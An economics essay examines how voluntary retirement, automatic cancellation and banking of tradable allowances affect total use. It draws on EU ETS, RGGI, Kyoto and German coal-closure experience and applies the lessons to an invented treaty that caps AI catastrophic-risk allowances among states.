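In year 1, C's 16 are less than S, which is 45. If the states in D also retired their 57, the total of 73 would exceed S by 28, and use would fall by that amount, from 55 to 27. If C and D retired everything they had to spare in all three years, the world would use 81, the same as if unused shares lapsed.

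The first phase of the EU carbon market had the same problem on a large scale. Asproudis and Weyman Jones (2011), in *Third parties' participation in tradable permits market*, compared the surplus of permits with environmental groups' income and concluded that the groups could have bought up the excess. That might have supported the price. But companies let 378 million permits expire unused at the end of that phase, so the groups would have reduced emissions only by cancelling more than that number.

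When states can save allowances, the effect of retiring some depends on whether the saved stock would ever run out. Prices give some idea of what owners expect. The lowest successful bid for a sulphur dioxide permit was $433.25 in EPA's *2007 SO2 Allowance Auction*, $62 in its *2009 SO2 Allowance Auction* and $36.20 in its *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*. Whatever caused the fall, buyers in 2010 evidently expected permits to be much less scarce than buyers in 2007 had. Some of the permits that charities retired in 2007 might otherwise have sat unused in a power company's savings.

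The same could happen with AI. If safeguards improved so much that world demand never again reached 100 allowances a year, C's retirements would have prevented nothing. But C would have lost little, because the allowances would also have become almost worthless.

Retiring unused allowances does less damage than reallocating them when the registry is wrong. In the earlier case, where C secretly uses 10 allowances, reallocating its apparent surplus of 16 raises world use to 110 in year 3. If C retires the 16 instead, A and B can use only 79 and world use is 94, which is more than the 84 the registry shows but within the limit.

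### What C gives up

If the regime takes back unused allowances without paying for them, C loses nothing by retiring them first, and its people become slightly safer. The same is true for every state in D, so they could all retire their spare allowances, which would turn the recall rule into a lapse rule. To prevent that, A and B would have to pay cash or provide access to their AI.

Suppose developers in A and B pay the market price for allowances and states can't bank them. In this invented example, the first allowance is worth $10 billion to the developers, and each further one is worth steadily less, reaching zero at the total number they want. That total is 100 in year 2 and 200 in year 3. They have 22 of their own and can buy 73 more if C sells its unused allowances, or 57 if C retires them.

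| | Price, year 2 | Price, year 3 | C earns over both years | D earns over both years | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C sells | $0.5 billion | $5.25 billion | $92 billion | $328 billion | $420 billion |
| C retires | $2.1 billion | $6.05 billion | nothing | $465 billion | $465 billion |

C gives up $92 billion by retiring its unused shares. In year 1, when the limit is slack and the price is zero, retiring them costs C nothing and also prevents nothing.

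Retirement also makes the remaining allowances scarcer, which raises D's income by $137 billion. D could compensate C in full and still gain. The gain is large because the limit only just binds in year 2, so a small cut in supply more than quadruples the price. With a different demand curve, C and D might lose money overall. A and B would also object, with some justification, that the sellers were acting as a cartel.

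However, D stands for all the governments in the rest of the world, and each would prefer the others to pay C.

### Why every state would rather another one did it

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. A lower chance of global catastrophe is one.

Let M be the harm that one more allowance does to the whole world, in money, and f the share of it that falls on one state. If the price of an allowance is p, the world is better off when the state retires it if M > p. The state itself is better off only if

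f × M > p

Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people, spread evenly over the world's population, and governments value each expected death at $1 million. Using one allowance then causes 10,000 expected deaths, so the harm M is $10 billion. C has 18% of the world's people and bears $1.8 billion of that harm. In year 2, if allowances sell for $0.5 billion, C gains more by retiring one than by selling it. In year 3 they sell for $5.25 billion, so C gains more by selling, even though the sale does the world almost twice as much harm as C earns. A country of 80 million bears only $100 million of the harm and would sell in both years.

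The result depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. If catastrophe means a million deaths, M is $10 million, and at these prices the world as a whole would gain from the sale. If it means human extinction, M is $80 billion, C's part of that is $14.4 billion, and C would retire its allowances even if no other state did.

Ferrari and colleagues describe the same problem for citizens who buy pollution permits. If n identical citizens suffer from the pollution, each compares the price with 1/n of the total damage, so together they buy far too few. If some suffer more than others, the standard theory predicts that only the one who suffers most will buy any. Giving the permits to citizens at the start doesn't help, because each then has a reason, as C and D would, to sell most of them and leave it to others to reduce the pollution.

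Even so, Smith and Yates, whose 2003 model Ferrari and colleagues build on, found that letting citizens buy and retire permits never makes society worse off. Retirement can bring pollution closer to the best level if the regulator has issued too many permits. If it has issued the right number or too few, citizens won't find it worthwhile to buy. In a large population they will seldom buy, so opening the market to them usually changes nothing.

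The possibility of retirement might still affect how companies behave. Malueg and Yates (2006), in *Citizen participation in pollution permit markets*, modelled companies and citizens both trying to influence regulation. The World Bank's *Permits and participation* summarises their finding that the mere presence of citizens who can buy permits gives industry less reason to lobby for too many, since citizens may retire the extra ones. In an AI treaty, A and B would likewise gain less from a generous limit if C could cancel part of it.

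Other economists are less confident that retirement is harmless. Benoît Sévi points out that the favourable result assumes citizens have accurate expectations and don't mind uncertainty. If they overestimate the damage, or pay extra to avoid the risk of it, they may retire too many permits. This objection applies strongly to AI because estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ so widely. A government that believes the most pessimistic forecasts might cancel allowances that would have allowed useful and fairly safe research.

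Asproudis and Gil-Moltó (2014), in *Pollution and environmentalists' participation in emissions trading systems*, found that pollution can be higher when an environmental group takes part in the market. If the group cares only moderately about emissions, companies in their model invest more in clean technology but also produce more. This is less of a concern when the total is fixed and the limit binds, because extra output would need allowances that no longer exist. It could matter in a slack year such as year 1, when developers have room to expand.

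Letting citizens buy permits also has a drawback for regulators who rely on companies for information. Kwerel's 1977 mechanism gives companies a reason to report their clean-up costs honestly, so the regulator can work out how many permits to issue. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* shows that this incentive fails when citizens also buy permits, and that a minimum price can restore it. An AI treaty that asked developers how much a tighter limit would cost them might need a similar fix.

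### Matched pledges

C could make its retirement conditional, for example by offering to retire one allowance for every one that the states in D retire. Each state would then get more safety for the income it gives up. If other states retire m allowances for every one of C's, C gains when

(1 + m) × f × M > p

At the year 3 price of $5.25 billion, C would need two matching allowances for each of its own. A country of 80 million would need 52.

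A group could do better by sharing the retirements in proportion to population. If the members together have a share F of the world's population and F × M > p, each member gains from the first allowances retired, whatever its own size. With these numbers, the members would need just over half of the world's population. C and D have 78%, so both could gain, but the price rises as they retire more, and at some point further retirements would no longer benefit them.

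Ferrari and colleagues propose a subsidy, which has the same effect as matching with public money. If citizens act on only a fraction R of the true damage, the regulator pays 1 − R of the price and the citizens pay the rest. The subsidy would be 82% of the price for C, acting alone, and 99% for a country of 80 million. Too large a subsidy leads to too many retirements, so Ferrari and colleagues advise a regulator who is unsure of R to assume the highest plausible value, which makes the subsidy smaller. An AI regime could fund the subsidy by auctioning recalled allowances, in which case most of the money would come from A and B.

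Laboratory experiments suggest that people free-ride less than the theory predicts. In the usual game, players choose how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Ferrari and colleagues report that players typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money in the first round, but about 10% by the last. In one experiment, the average contribution near the end was 4% when each player's return on a unit contributed was 0.3, and 27% when it was 0.7. Groups that stay together also cooperate more than groups whose members change.

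Treaty states would be a small group that meets every year, which is encouraging. But the players in these games risked small sums, while C would give up tens of billions of dollars. The decline over repeated rounds is also a bad sign for a pledge that C has to renew annually.

With retirement, unlike most international promises, the registry can carry out the exchange, so no state has to go first and hope that the others follow. States could agree on a target, say 40 allowances, and a deadline, then place their pledged allowances in a holding account. If the pledges reach the target in time, the registry cancels them all at once; otherwise it returns them.

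The target is hard to choose. If pledges are likely to exceed it easily, each state is tempted to withdraw because the deal would survive without it. If the target requires every state's pledge, any one state can end the deal by withdrawing. A country of 80 million would lose about $4 billion worth of safety if a 40-allowance deal collapsed, so a buyer could tempt it to withdraw by offering the market price plus a little over $4 billion. A and B could afford this, since they would be bidding over $5 billion for each allowance.

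The pledges would also have to specify which year's allowances count. Otherwise a state could match C's year 3 allowances with its own from year 1, which would have expired unused anyway. The state would appear to have met its pledge, but the world's risk would have fallen by only half as much as the registry showed.

### When a later conference issues more

Cancellation can make an allowance permanently unusable, but it can't stop states from creating another one. Suppose C retires 48 allowances over the first three years, and the states then meet to set the limit for the next three. If they raise it from 300 to 348, the world may use as many allowances over the six years as it would have if C had retired none, and the only gain would be that some of the risk comes later.

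C would get 18% of the additional 48, or 8.6 allowances, and could retire those too. The other 39.4 would belong to other states. If the conference replaces a fraction θ of what C retired, and other states use the replacements, only

R × (1 − θ)

of the R retired allowances count in the end.

A and B would have a strong reason to press for this, because C's retirements raise the price they pay for allowances, from $5.25 billion to $6.05 billion in year 3 of the example above. They might also sincerely argue that the world has run less risk than planned and can accept some more.

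The treaty could undo retirement by accident. Suppose states agree on a budget of 1,000 allowances over ten years and base each new limit on how much of it is left. By the end of year 3 they have issued 300, used 252 and retired 48. If they subtract the allowances used, 748 remain, and C's 48 are back in the budget. The treaty would need to specify that states subtract the allowances issued, which leaves 700.

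The EU's experience shows how readily cancellation rules can change. The EU automatically cancels surplus permits once its reserve passes a set size, but it supplied its Innovation Fund with permits that, according to the European Commission (2023), it would otherwise have invalidated. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the automatic cancellations. Neither decision restored permits that had already been cancelled, but in both cases governments had a chance to reconsider before the permits were cancelled. Voluntary retirement allows no time to reconsider, so reversing it requires openly issuing new allowances.

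C could ask for a rule that the conference may raise the limit only with the consent of the states that have retired allowances. That would protect C's sacrifice, but A and B might refuse to give C a veto. A complete ban on new allowances would go too far, because if C had retired too many out of exaggerated fear, issuing more would be the only remedy.

If the treaty permits saving, C could also hold its 48 allowances until the conference has fixed the next limit, then cancel them if the limit stays at 300 and keep them if it rises. A and B would know that they would lose those cancellations if the limit rose. But while C waited, it would own allowances worth billions of dollars each, and its finance ministry might be tempted to sell them.

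## Limits that shrink automatically when unused allowances pile up

A treaty could cancel surplus allowances automatically, so that state C's finance ministry isn't tempted to sell them. Suppose states may save and transfer allowances freely, but at the end of each year the registry cancels any savings above a combined total of 20 allowances.

In year 1 of the worked example, states use 55 allowances and save 45. The registry cancels 25 to bring the savings down to the threshold of 20. In year 2 states use 105 of their 120 allowances and carry forward 15, which is below the threshold, so the registry cancels none. In year 3 they use all 115. The three-year total is 275, which means a 1 in 364 chance of catastrophe. The total would be 300 with free saving and 255 with no saving. In this example, any threshold between 0 and 45 gives a total of 255 plus the threshold.

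The rule can also offset voluntary retirement. If C retires its 16 spare allowances in year 1, states save 29 instead of 45. The registry then cancels 9 instead of 25, which leaves 20 as before, and the total is still 275. C has given up 16 allowances without making anyone safer. Without the automatic rule, retiring them would have lowered the total from 300 to 284.

The EU carbon market has had a rule of this type for several years, and the same problem has come up there.

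### The EU's Market Stability Reserve

The EU designed the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, to deal with the surplus of permits that built up after the 2008 financial crisis. The reserve takes permits out of the market, and the EU cancels some of them in a separate step.

Around the start of June each year, the European Commission publishes the surplus of permits in circulation at the end of the previous year. It adds up the permits issued to companies since 2008, leaving out those in the reserve, and subtracts those used to cover emissions and those that holders have cancelled voluntarily. For the end of 2025, it reported a surplus of 1,023,494,202 permits, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. The next step depends on the size of the surplus.

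| Surplus in circulation | What the reserve does over 12 months | Change if a holder retires one permit before the count |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | takes in 24% of the surplus | takes in 0.24 of a permit less |
| 833 to 1,096 million | takes in everything above 833 million | takes in one permit less |
| 400 to 833 million | nothing | none |
| Below 400 million | releases 100 million | none |

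The band from 833 to 1,096 million prevents a sudden jump, because at 1,096 million, 24% of the surplus is 263 million, which is also the amount by which the surplus exceeds 833 million.

The latest surplus falls in that band, so the reserve will take in 190,494,202 permits between September 2026 and August 2027. Governments supply them by auctioning fewer permits, with each government's cut proportional to its share of the auctions. Companies keep every permit they already hold. Germany contributed 66.8 million permits in 2025, according to the Council of the EU.

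Since 2023, the EU has voided any permits in the reserve above 400 million. It voided 270.5 million on 1 January 2025. Another 269.7 million entered the reserve during 2025, and by 1 January 2026 it held 400 million again. WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026) gives the total voided by the end of 2024 as 3.2 billion, about two years of emissions from the whole market.

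### Keeping surplus permits instead of destroying them

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop voiding permits in the reserve above 400 million and to keep them there instead. Its *Questions and Answers on the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* explains that a bigger buffer would help when permits are scarce or their price swings sharply. It also argues that the change has no immediate effect on the market, because permits would leave the reserve only in a shortage or a price spike.

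Parliament and the member states both wanted something milder. Parliament voted to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold to 650 million (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). The member states wanted to suspend cancellations until the end of 2030 and then apply a threshold of 800 million (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). On 20 October 2026 the two sides settled on 700 million, to apply as soon as the law is in force. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Adnkronos, *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*, 24 November 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, still had to adopt it formally.

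Based on the Commission's published volumes, the reserve should hold about 647 million permits at the end of 2026. The EU would void 247 million of them on 1 January 2027 under the old threshold of 400 million, but none if the new threshold of 700 million is in force by then. The reserve should reach about 774 million by the end of August 2027, so cancellations would probably resume in January 2028 on a smaller scale.

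The EU might change the rules again before then. In July 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform, which ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) summarises. From 2028 the reserve would take in 12% of a large surplus each year instead of 24%, and the upper threshold would fall from 1,096 million to 947 million allowances. From 2029 all the thresholds would fall by 4% a year, because the cap is shrinking and fixed thresholds would become looser relative to the market.

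Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, welcomed the falling thresholds but warned that a lower intake and an end to cancellation would make the reserve less able to remove surplus permits permanently. They calculated that emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap if companies gradually used the extra permits in the Commission's plan, even without counting those in the reserve. Their analysis predates the October deal and assumed that cancellation would end altogether in January 2027, so it somewhat overstates the damage to the reserve.

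In an AI treaty, a buffer of this kind would defeat the purpose of the rule. Suppose the registry stored the 25 surplus allowances from year 1 instead of cancelling them, and released them when allowances became scarce in year 3, when A and B want far more than they can get. States would use 140 allowances that year and 300 in all, the same as with free saving. A reserve can protect companies from price spikes, but a spike in the price of risk allowances is a sign that the limit is working.

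### Retiring early and retiring late

Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, explained how the reserve alters the waterbed effect. Suppose a company leaves one permit unused while the surplus is above the upper line. At the next count the surplus is one permit larger, so the reserve takes in an extra 0.24. The year after, it takes in 24% of the remaining 0.76, and so on. After n counts the reserve has taken in

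1 − 0.76ⁿ

of the unused permit. That comes to 42% after two counts and 75% after five. With the 12% rate that the Commission wants from 2028, five counts would take in only 47%. If the EU later voids the permits, the total has fallen by that much and the company's restraint has made a lasting difference.

Saving permits lowers the total only for a time, because the reserve stops taking in permits when the surplus drops below 833 million. A tonne saved early is included in more counts of the surplus than a tonne saved late, so it lowers the total more. Likewise, using more allowances early raises the total. If state A uses 10 more allowances in year 1 of the worked example, states save 35 instead of 45, the registry cancels 15 instead of 25, and the total rises from 275 to 285.

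Retiring a permit has a different effect from leaving it unused. The Commission subtracts voluntarily cancelled permits when it calculates the surplus, so retiring one shrinks the surplus and the reserve takes in less. If the reserve will take in 24% of the surplus at each of the next five counts, retiring one permit now lowers the total by only 0.25, because the reserve takes in 0.75 less. When the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, as it is now, retiring a permit does not lower the total, provided that the EU would have voided the permit that this keeps out of the reserve.

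Gerlagh and Heijmans (2019) suggested a way round this in *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program*. Someone who wants to reduce emissions should buy a permit, keep it until the reserve stops taking permits in, and then retire it. While the buyer holds the permit, it counts towards the surplus, so the reserve takes in at least as many permits as it would have otherwise. Retiring the permit later then reduces the supply further.

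How much this achieves depends on what the permit's previous owner would have done with it. If the owner would have saved it until after the reserve stopped taking in permits, the purchase doesn't change the surplus, and the total falls by one permit. If the owner would have used it at once, and cuts a tonne of emissions instead, the purchase makes the surplus one permit larger. After five counts at 24%, the reserve has taken in an extra 0.75 permits, so the total falls by 1.75, including the retired permit. Most purchases would probably fall between these cases.

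C could do the same. If it saves its 16 allowances in year 1 and retires them in year 2, after the registry has counted the savings, states use 259 allowances instead of 275.

This works only if the registry leaves C's savings alone. The EU's reserve does leave savings alone, because it reduces future auctions and doesn't cancel allowances that companies already hold. If an AI treaty copied it, the registry would issue 25 fewer allowances in year 2. Each state would lose a share proportional to its population, so C would lose 4.5 and A 1.25. The registry could instead cancel the same fraction of every state's savings. If it cancelled 25 of the 45 saved allowances, C would keep about 7 of its 16.

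The second method would also bring back the incentive to use allowances before they disappear, because the registry would cancel more than half of what each state saved. Reducing the next issue is fairer to savers and gives states much less reason to use their allowances early.

The main weakness of retiring valuable permits late is that holders have to keep them for years, and the rules can change in the meantime, as the EU's did in 2026.

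### Germany's coal plants

When a national policy closes a power station, the government can prevent the waterbed effect by cancelling allowances from its own auctions. *Transfer, surrender and cancellation of allowances* limits these cancellations to the plant's average emissions over the five years before the closure. Hermann, Graichen and Keimeyer (2022), in *Ausgleich der Auswirkungen der Beendigung der Kohleverstromung auf den EU-Emissionshandel*, a study for Germany's environment agency, treat this average as an annual limit.

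German law is stricter than that. The government may cancel only as many permits as the closure has really saved in emissions, minus those the reserve has already taken off the market, and it must commission at least two independent expert reports to work out the number. Hermann and colleagues proposed doing this in four steps:

1. Model the European electricity market for the past year with and without the closure. Other power stations produce more when a coal plant shuts, so the net saving is smaller than the plant's own emissions.
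2. Model the reserve to find how many of the freed permits it removes permanently.
3. Work out the legal maximum from the plant's past emissions.
4. Compare the result of the first two steps with that maximum.

Germany first used the procedure for two lignite units that it closed in 2022, Neurath A and Frechen, with a combined capacity of 496 megawatts. It notified the European Commission on 28 December 2023. Szabo (2024), in *German govt notified Brussels of intent to cancel up to 12 mln*, puts the maximum cancellation at 12.25 million permits. Under the timetable in the Commission's *Notification by Germany of voluntary cancellation for plants closed in 2022* (2024), Germany has to report the exact number by 31 May of a given year and cancel the permits between 1 September and 31 December.

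The number for the first year was 514,000, about 4% of the maximum. Agence Europe's *Germany cancels emission allowances from European Emissions Trading System for first time* (2025) reports that the closures had avoided around 890,000 tonnes of emissions in 2023 and that Germany left the rest of the freed permits to the reserve. The figures fit Perino's formula very closely. The surplus was above the upper line at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024, so the reserve took in 24% twice:

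890,000 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 514,000

The next count of surplus permits appears to have undone this cancellation. Germany held the permits back from its auctions in autumn 2025, which made the surplus at the end of that year 514,000 smaller. The surplus was in the range where the reserve takes in everything above 833 million, so the reserve will take in 514,000 fewer permits between September 2026 and August 2027, and governments will auction 514,000 more. This follows from the Commission's formula, assuming companies would have emitted the same amount either way. German officials could not have known in mid-2025 how large the surplus would be.

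In May 2026 Germany dealt with the emissions that the same two units had saved in 2024. Argus Media's *Germany notifies EU of more ETS allowance cancellations* (2026) reports two possible results. If the reserve absorbed all the freed permits, Germany would cancel none, and if it absorbed only some of them, Germany would cancel 687,000. (If the method was the same as the year before, 687,000 corresponds to about 1.19 million tonnes saved.)

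The answer depended on the surplus at the end of 2025, which the Commission published on 1 June. The surplus was 1,023 million permits, within the band where the reserve absorbs every extra permit, so Germany's figure should be zero.

That zero would be correct if the EU cancelled the permits the reserve absorbed. But if the 700 million threshold is in force by January 2027, the freed permits will remain in the reserve for at least another year. Germany would then be relying on a future cancellation that a later reform could prevent.

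A larger case is due in 2027. The Brussels Times' *Germany moves to cancel carbon market allowances as power plants shut down* (2026) reports that Germany told the Commission in November 2025 that it intended to cancel permits for 14 installations closed in 2024. For those plants, the experts will have to decide whether an unused permit in the reserve counts as permanently removed.

An AI treaty could avoid most of these complications by counting retired allowances toward the threshold as if states had still saved them. In year 1, C retires 16 allowances and states save 29, so the registry applies the threshold to all 45. It cancels 25 as before, which leaves only 4. States then use 104 allowances in year 2 and 100 in year 3, for a three-year total of 259. C's retirement lowers total use by the full 16 allowances, and C doesn't have to time it carefully.

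The EU lets some governments cancel permits from their auctions to help meet national targets for emissions outside the carbon market. The Commission still counts those permits, about 37 million between 2021 and 2025, as in circulation. It could do the same for permits that holders retire.

### Cuts that everyone expects

Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) found in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* that a promise to cut future emissions can increase total emissions in the EU. If a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years, companies expect permits to be less scarce then. Saving permits becomes less attractive, so today's price falls and companies emit more now. Under a fixed cap, this would only make emissions happen earlier. With the reserve, the smaller surplus means that the reserve takes in fewer permits and the EU voids fewer, which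 leaves more available for emissions.

The worked example shows the effect only if states look ahead when deciding how much to save. The table below keeps the demand and the 5% interest rate from the earlier case in which states saved with year 3 in mind. The registry still cancels everything above 20 by issuing fewer allowances the next year.

| What states do | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Used in all | Cancelled automatically | Chance of catastrophe |
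|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ahead, no promises | 34 | 64 | 120 | 218 | 82 | 1 in 460 |
| C retires 16 in year 1 | 34 | 64 | 120 | 218 | 66 | 1 in 460 |
| C promises to save 16 and retire them in year 3 | 30 | 56 | 104 | 190 | 94 | 1 in 526 |
| A promises to want only 60 in year 3, not 120 | 46 | 88 | 120 | 254 | 46 | 1 in 394 |

States that look ahead save many more allowances than the 45 nobody wants in year 1, so the registry cancels more and states use 218 instead of 275. Before any retirement, states always use 120 allowances in year 3, because the rule leaves 20 saved allowances and the treaty issues 100 new ones.

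A's promise roughly halves its demand for allowances in year 3, but A, B and the others still take all 120 that year. The price of a year 3 allowance falls by more than half, so states have less reason to save in years 1 and 2. They use 36 more allowances in those two years, and the registry cancels 36 fewer. If A instead halved its year 1 demand, from 30 to 15, total use would fall by about 9.

C's promise has the opposite effect. Other states expect allowances to be scarcer in year 3, so they save more in advance and the registry cancels more. C gives up 16 allowances, and the total falls by 28. Gerlagh and Heijmans describe this result, in which retiring one permit late removes more than one from the total.

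The size of these effects depends on how far ahead states plan. If they save only what nobody wants that year, A's promise changes nothing and the total stays at 275. Owners in the American sulphur programme planned for later years, which is some evidence that governments and AI companies would too. But those owners knew in advance when their limit would tighten, and nobody knows how many risk allowances AI developers will want in three years.

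Under an AI treaty with automatic cancellation, an AI power that promises future restraint could therefore increase near-term risk. A pledge to stop training larger models from 2030 would lower the expected price of allowances in 2030, so developers would use more allowances before then. To prevent this, A could retire some of its future allowances when it makes the promise. In the example, it would have to retire enough of its year 3 allowances to keep their price from falling.

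### Cutting new supply by the whole surplus

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, has used a simpler rule. Its first caps were far too loose after 2009, and companies saved a large stock of permits. The participating states left those permits valid and reduced the caps for later years by the number saved.

They did this three times, each for a different batch of savings.

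| Savings counted | Permits removed from later caps | Years over which the states spread the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Permits from 2009–2011 | about 57 million | 2014–2020 |
| Permits from 2012–2013 | about 82 million | 2015–2020 |
| Stock left at the end of 2020 | about 95 million | 2021–2025 |

In 2015 RGGI's first two adjustments together lowered the cap from about 89 million short tons to about 67 million. Each adjustment had a clear purpose and a fixed size, and companies could plan for it once the states had counted the unused permits. Unlike the EU, RGGI had no intake rate and no stock of withdrawn permits that governments might later release.

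In the worked example, the registry could count the 45 allowances saved in year 1 and issue 22.5 fewer in each of the next two years. If states save only allowances that nobody wants, they use 55, 105 and 95. The total of 255 is the same as without saving, although states still have some choice over when to use their allowances.

Retiring allowances before the count is as futile as it is under the EU's rule. If C retires 16 allowances in year 1, the registry counts 29 instead of 45 and cuts later issues by that amount, so the total is still 255. If C waits until after the count, the total falls to 239. Waiting is much easier here than in the EU because the registry counts once, on a known date, while the EU's reserve may keep taking in permits for years.

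The drawback is that countries must agree to each adjustment unless the treaty schedules the adjustments in advance. RGGI's members are neighbouring American states with similar climate policies. A and B would have more reason than those states to resist each new count, because by year 3 A and B would be the ones who wanted the allowances.

### Cancelling a fixed share at issue

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, which covers a market in carbon credits, uses a rule that does not depend on the size of the surplus. Each credit represents a tonne of emissions that a project, such as a wind farm, has prevented. A buyer can use the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions, so trading a genuine credit would leave global emissions unchanged.

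The rules that countries agreed in 2021 require the registry to cancel at least 2% of credits when it issues them, so that the trade reduces emissions. Another 5% go to a fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, and the fund can sell them. For every 1,000 tonnes a project saves, 20 credits are cancelled, 50 go to the fund and 930 are available to the project. Buyers can therefore emit at most 980 extra tonnes. If the project exaggerated its savings by a little over 2%, the gain of 20 tonnes would be wiped out.

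A 2% rule for AI risk allowances would cancel 2 of the 100 issued each year. If states could save allowances freely, they would use 294 over three years instead of 300. The number cancelled would be unusually predictable because it wouldn't depend on anyone's savings, promises or forecasts. Voluntary retirement would also work normally, as the last column shows.

| Rule, with free transfers and saving | Used if C retires nothing | Used if C retires 16 in year 1 |
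|---|---|---|
| No automatic cancellation | 300 | 284 |
| Cancel 2% at issue | 294 | 278 |
| Cancel savings above 20 | 275 | 275 |
| Cut later issues by everything saved in year 1 | 255 | 255 |

(The table assumes that states save only what nobody wants.)

A fixed share does nothing about a large surplus. To cancel as many allowances as the threshold of 20 does, the treaty would need a rate of 8.3%, and states would have to choose it before they knew how much they would save. The treaty would cancel the same 8.3% even in a year when A and B wanted every allowance, and they would probably see this, correctly, as an ordinary cut in the limit. Cancelling 2% at issue is the same as setting a limit of 98 allowances, which states could simply agree to instead.

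## What states did with surplus carbon allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that states adopted in 1997, gave allowances to governments, whereas companies hold the permits in most of the markets described so far. Many governments ended up with far more allowances than they needed, and they tried to sell, save or cancel the surplus.

The treaty set limits on the emissions of 38 industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, known as the first commitment period. Each country received

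base-year emissions × target percentage × 5 years

in allowances of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The base year was usually 1990. Russia had emitted 3.32 billion tonnes in its base year and had a target of 100%, so it received 16.6 billion allowances.

### Where the surplus came from

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and heavy industry across the former Soviet bloc collapsed. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculate that by 1997 the bloc's emissions were already 2.22 billion tonnes a year below their base-year level. The allowances these countries received did not account for that fall, which left them with a surplus. The negotiators knew this and expected the United States to buy much of it.

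The US never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew, which left 36 countries with a combined target of 4% below base-year emissions. Morel and Shishlov estimate that the target would have been 22.5% below if it had excluded the cuts the former Soviet bloc made before 1997. The 36 countries cut emissions by 24%.

By late 2012, estimates of the total surplus had reached about 13 billion allowances, almost three times the European Union's annual emissions. The market analysis firm Point Carbon (2012) listed the surplus by country.

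| Country | Estimated surplus, millions of allowances |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,873 |
| Ukraine | 2,594 |
| Poland | 752 |
| Romania | 669 |
| United Kingdom | 514 |
| Germany | 489 |

Russia's final figure was a little lower. According to the UN climate secretariat's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (UNFCCC, 2016), the country emitted 11.19 billion tonnes over the five years. That left 5.43 billion allowances unused, a third of those it had received.

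Some of the surplus came from western Europe. Kollmuss (2013), in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, written for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, notes that emissions in many countries there had fallen dramatically since 1990, especially during the economic crisis. An unused British allowance could therefore reflect climate policy, a recession or both, and the registry recorded it the same way as an unused Russian one.

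### Selling the surplus

The treaty let governments sell allowances to each other, but there were few buyers. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that only nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their own allowances permitted. Kollmuss reproduces projections that put the combined shortfall of the EU countries, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein at about 455 million allowances, against a surplus of 13 billion. Canada would have needed about another 500 million if it had stayed in the treaty.

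Governments that did need allowances were also reluctant to buy them from countries that had made no effort to cut emissions. Qiao (2008), in *Green Investment Scheme (GIS)*, reports that some had vowed not to use such allowances. Sellers responded with Green Investment Schemes, promising to spend the revenue on climate and environmental projects. Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues say the schemes were meant to ensure the "climate integrity" of trade in surplus allowances. But Qiao notes that no international rule governed the schemes, so buyers had to rely on the terms of each contract.

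BusinessGreen's *Ukrainian government in biggest ever permit sell-off* describes advanced talks to sell more than 150 million allowances, which the article valued at about $3.5 billion. These allowances were about 6% of Ukraine's surplus.

Whether a scheme of this kind offsets the sale depends on how much the projects achieve. Suppose the buyer pays p for an allowance and uses it to emit a tonne that it would otherwise have cut. The seller spends the money on projects that save a tonne for every c spent, and a fraction a of those projects would not have happened without the money. Global emissions then change by

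1 − a × p/c

At a price of €10 and a cost of €20 a tonne, the sale adds half a tonne even if every project is new. If half the projects would have happened anyway, it adds three-quarters of a tonne. (These prices are invented.)

Projects funded through a Green Investment Scheme also lower the seller's own emissions, which leaves it with more spare allowances. If it can sell or save those too, somebody may eventually emit the tonnes that the projects saved. The seller therefore also needs to promise to cancel as many allowances as the projects free up.

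The same problem would arise if state C sold 16 AI risk allowances to state A and spent the money on safety. C creates only 2 allowances' worth of risk itself, so it would have to make A's or B's models safer. But A and B would then need fewer allowances for those models and could use the spare ones for something else. The money would reduce the world's risk only if someone cancelled the allowances it freed.

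Governments could also sell surplus allowances as project credits. Under Joint Implementation, a foreign investor paid for an emissions cut in a country such as Ukraine and received credits for it. The host country converted one of its own allowances into each credit, so that nobody could count the same tonne twice. This normally gives the host a reason to check the investor's claims, because if it issues a credit for a cut that never happened, it loses an allowance it needs. Kollmuss explains that a country with a large surplus instead had an incentive to approve as many credits as possible, because each one turned an allowance with few buyers into a credit that might sell.

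### Saving without a limit

Article 3.13 of the treaty let a country add its unused allowances to its allocation for the next period, with no maximum and no expiry date. Later rules capped the project credits a country could save at 2.5% of its allocation for each of the two main types. A country that held both allowances and credits could avoid this cap by handing in its credits first and saving its allowances.

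The second period ran from 2013 to 2020. Kollmuss warned that if countries used all 13 billion surplus allowances, those with targets for that period would need no further cuts until well beyond 2020. The new targets were also weak. They allowed the participating countries to emit 6.46 billion tonnes a year, while projections by Johannes Gütschow of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which Kollmuss reproduces, put their emissions under existing policies at 6.29 billion. Over eight years, the difference would have added a net 1.4 billion allowances to the surplus without any new climate policy.

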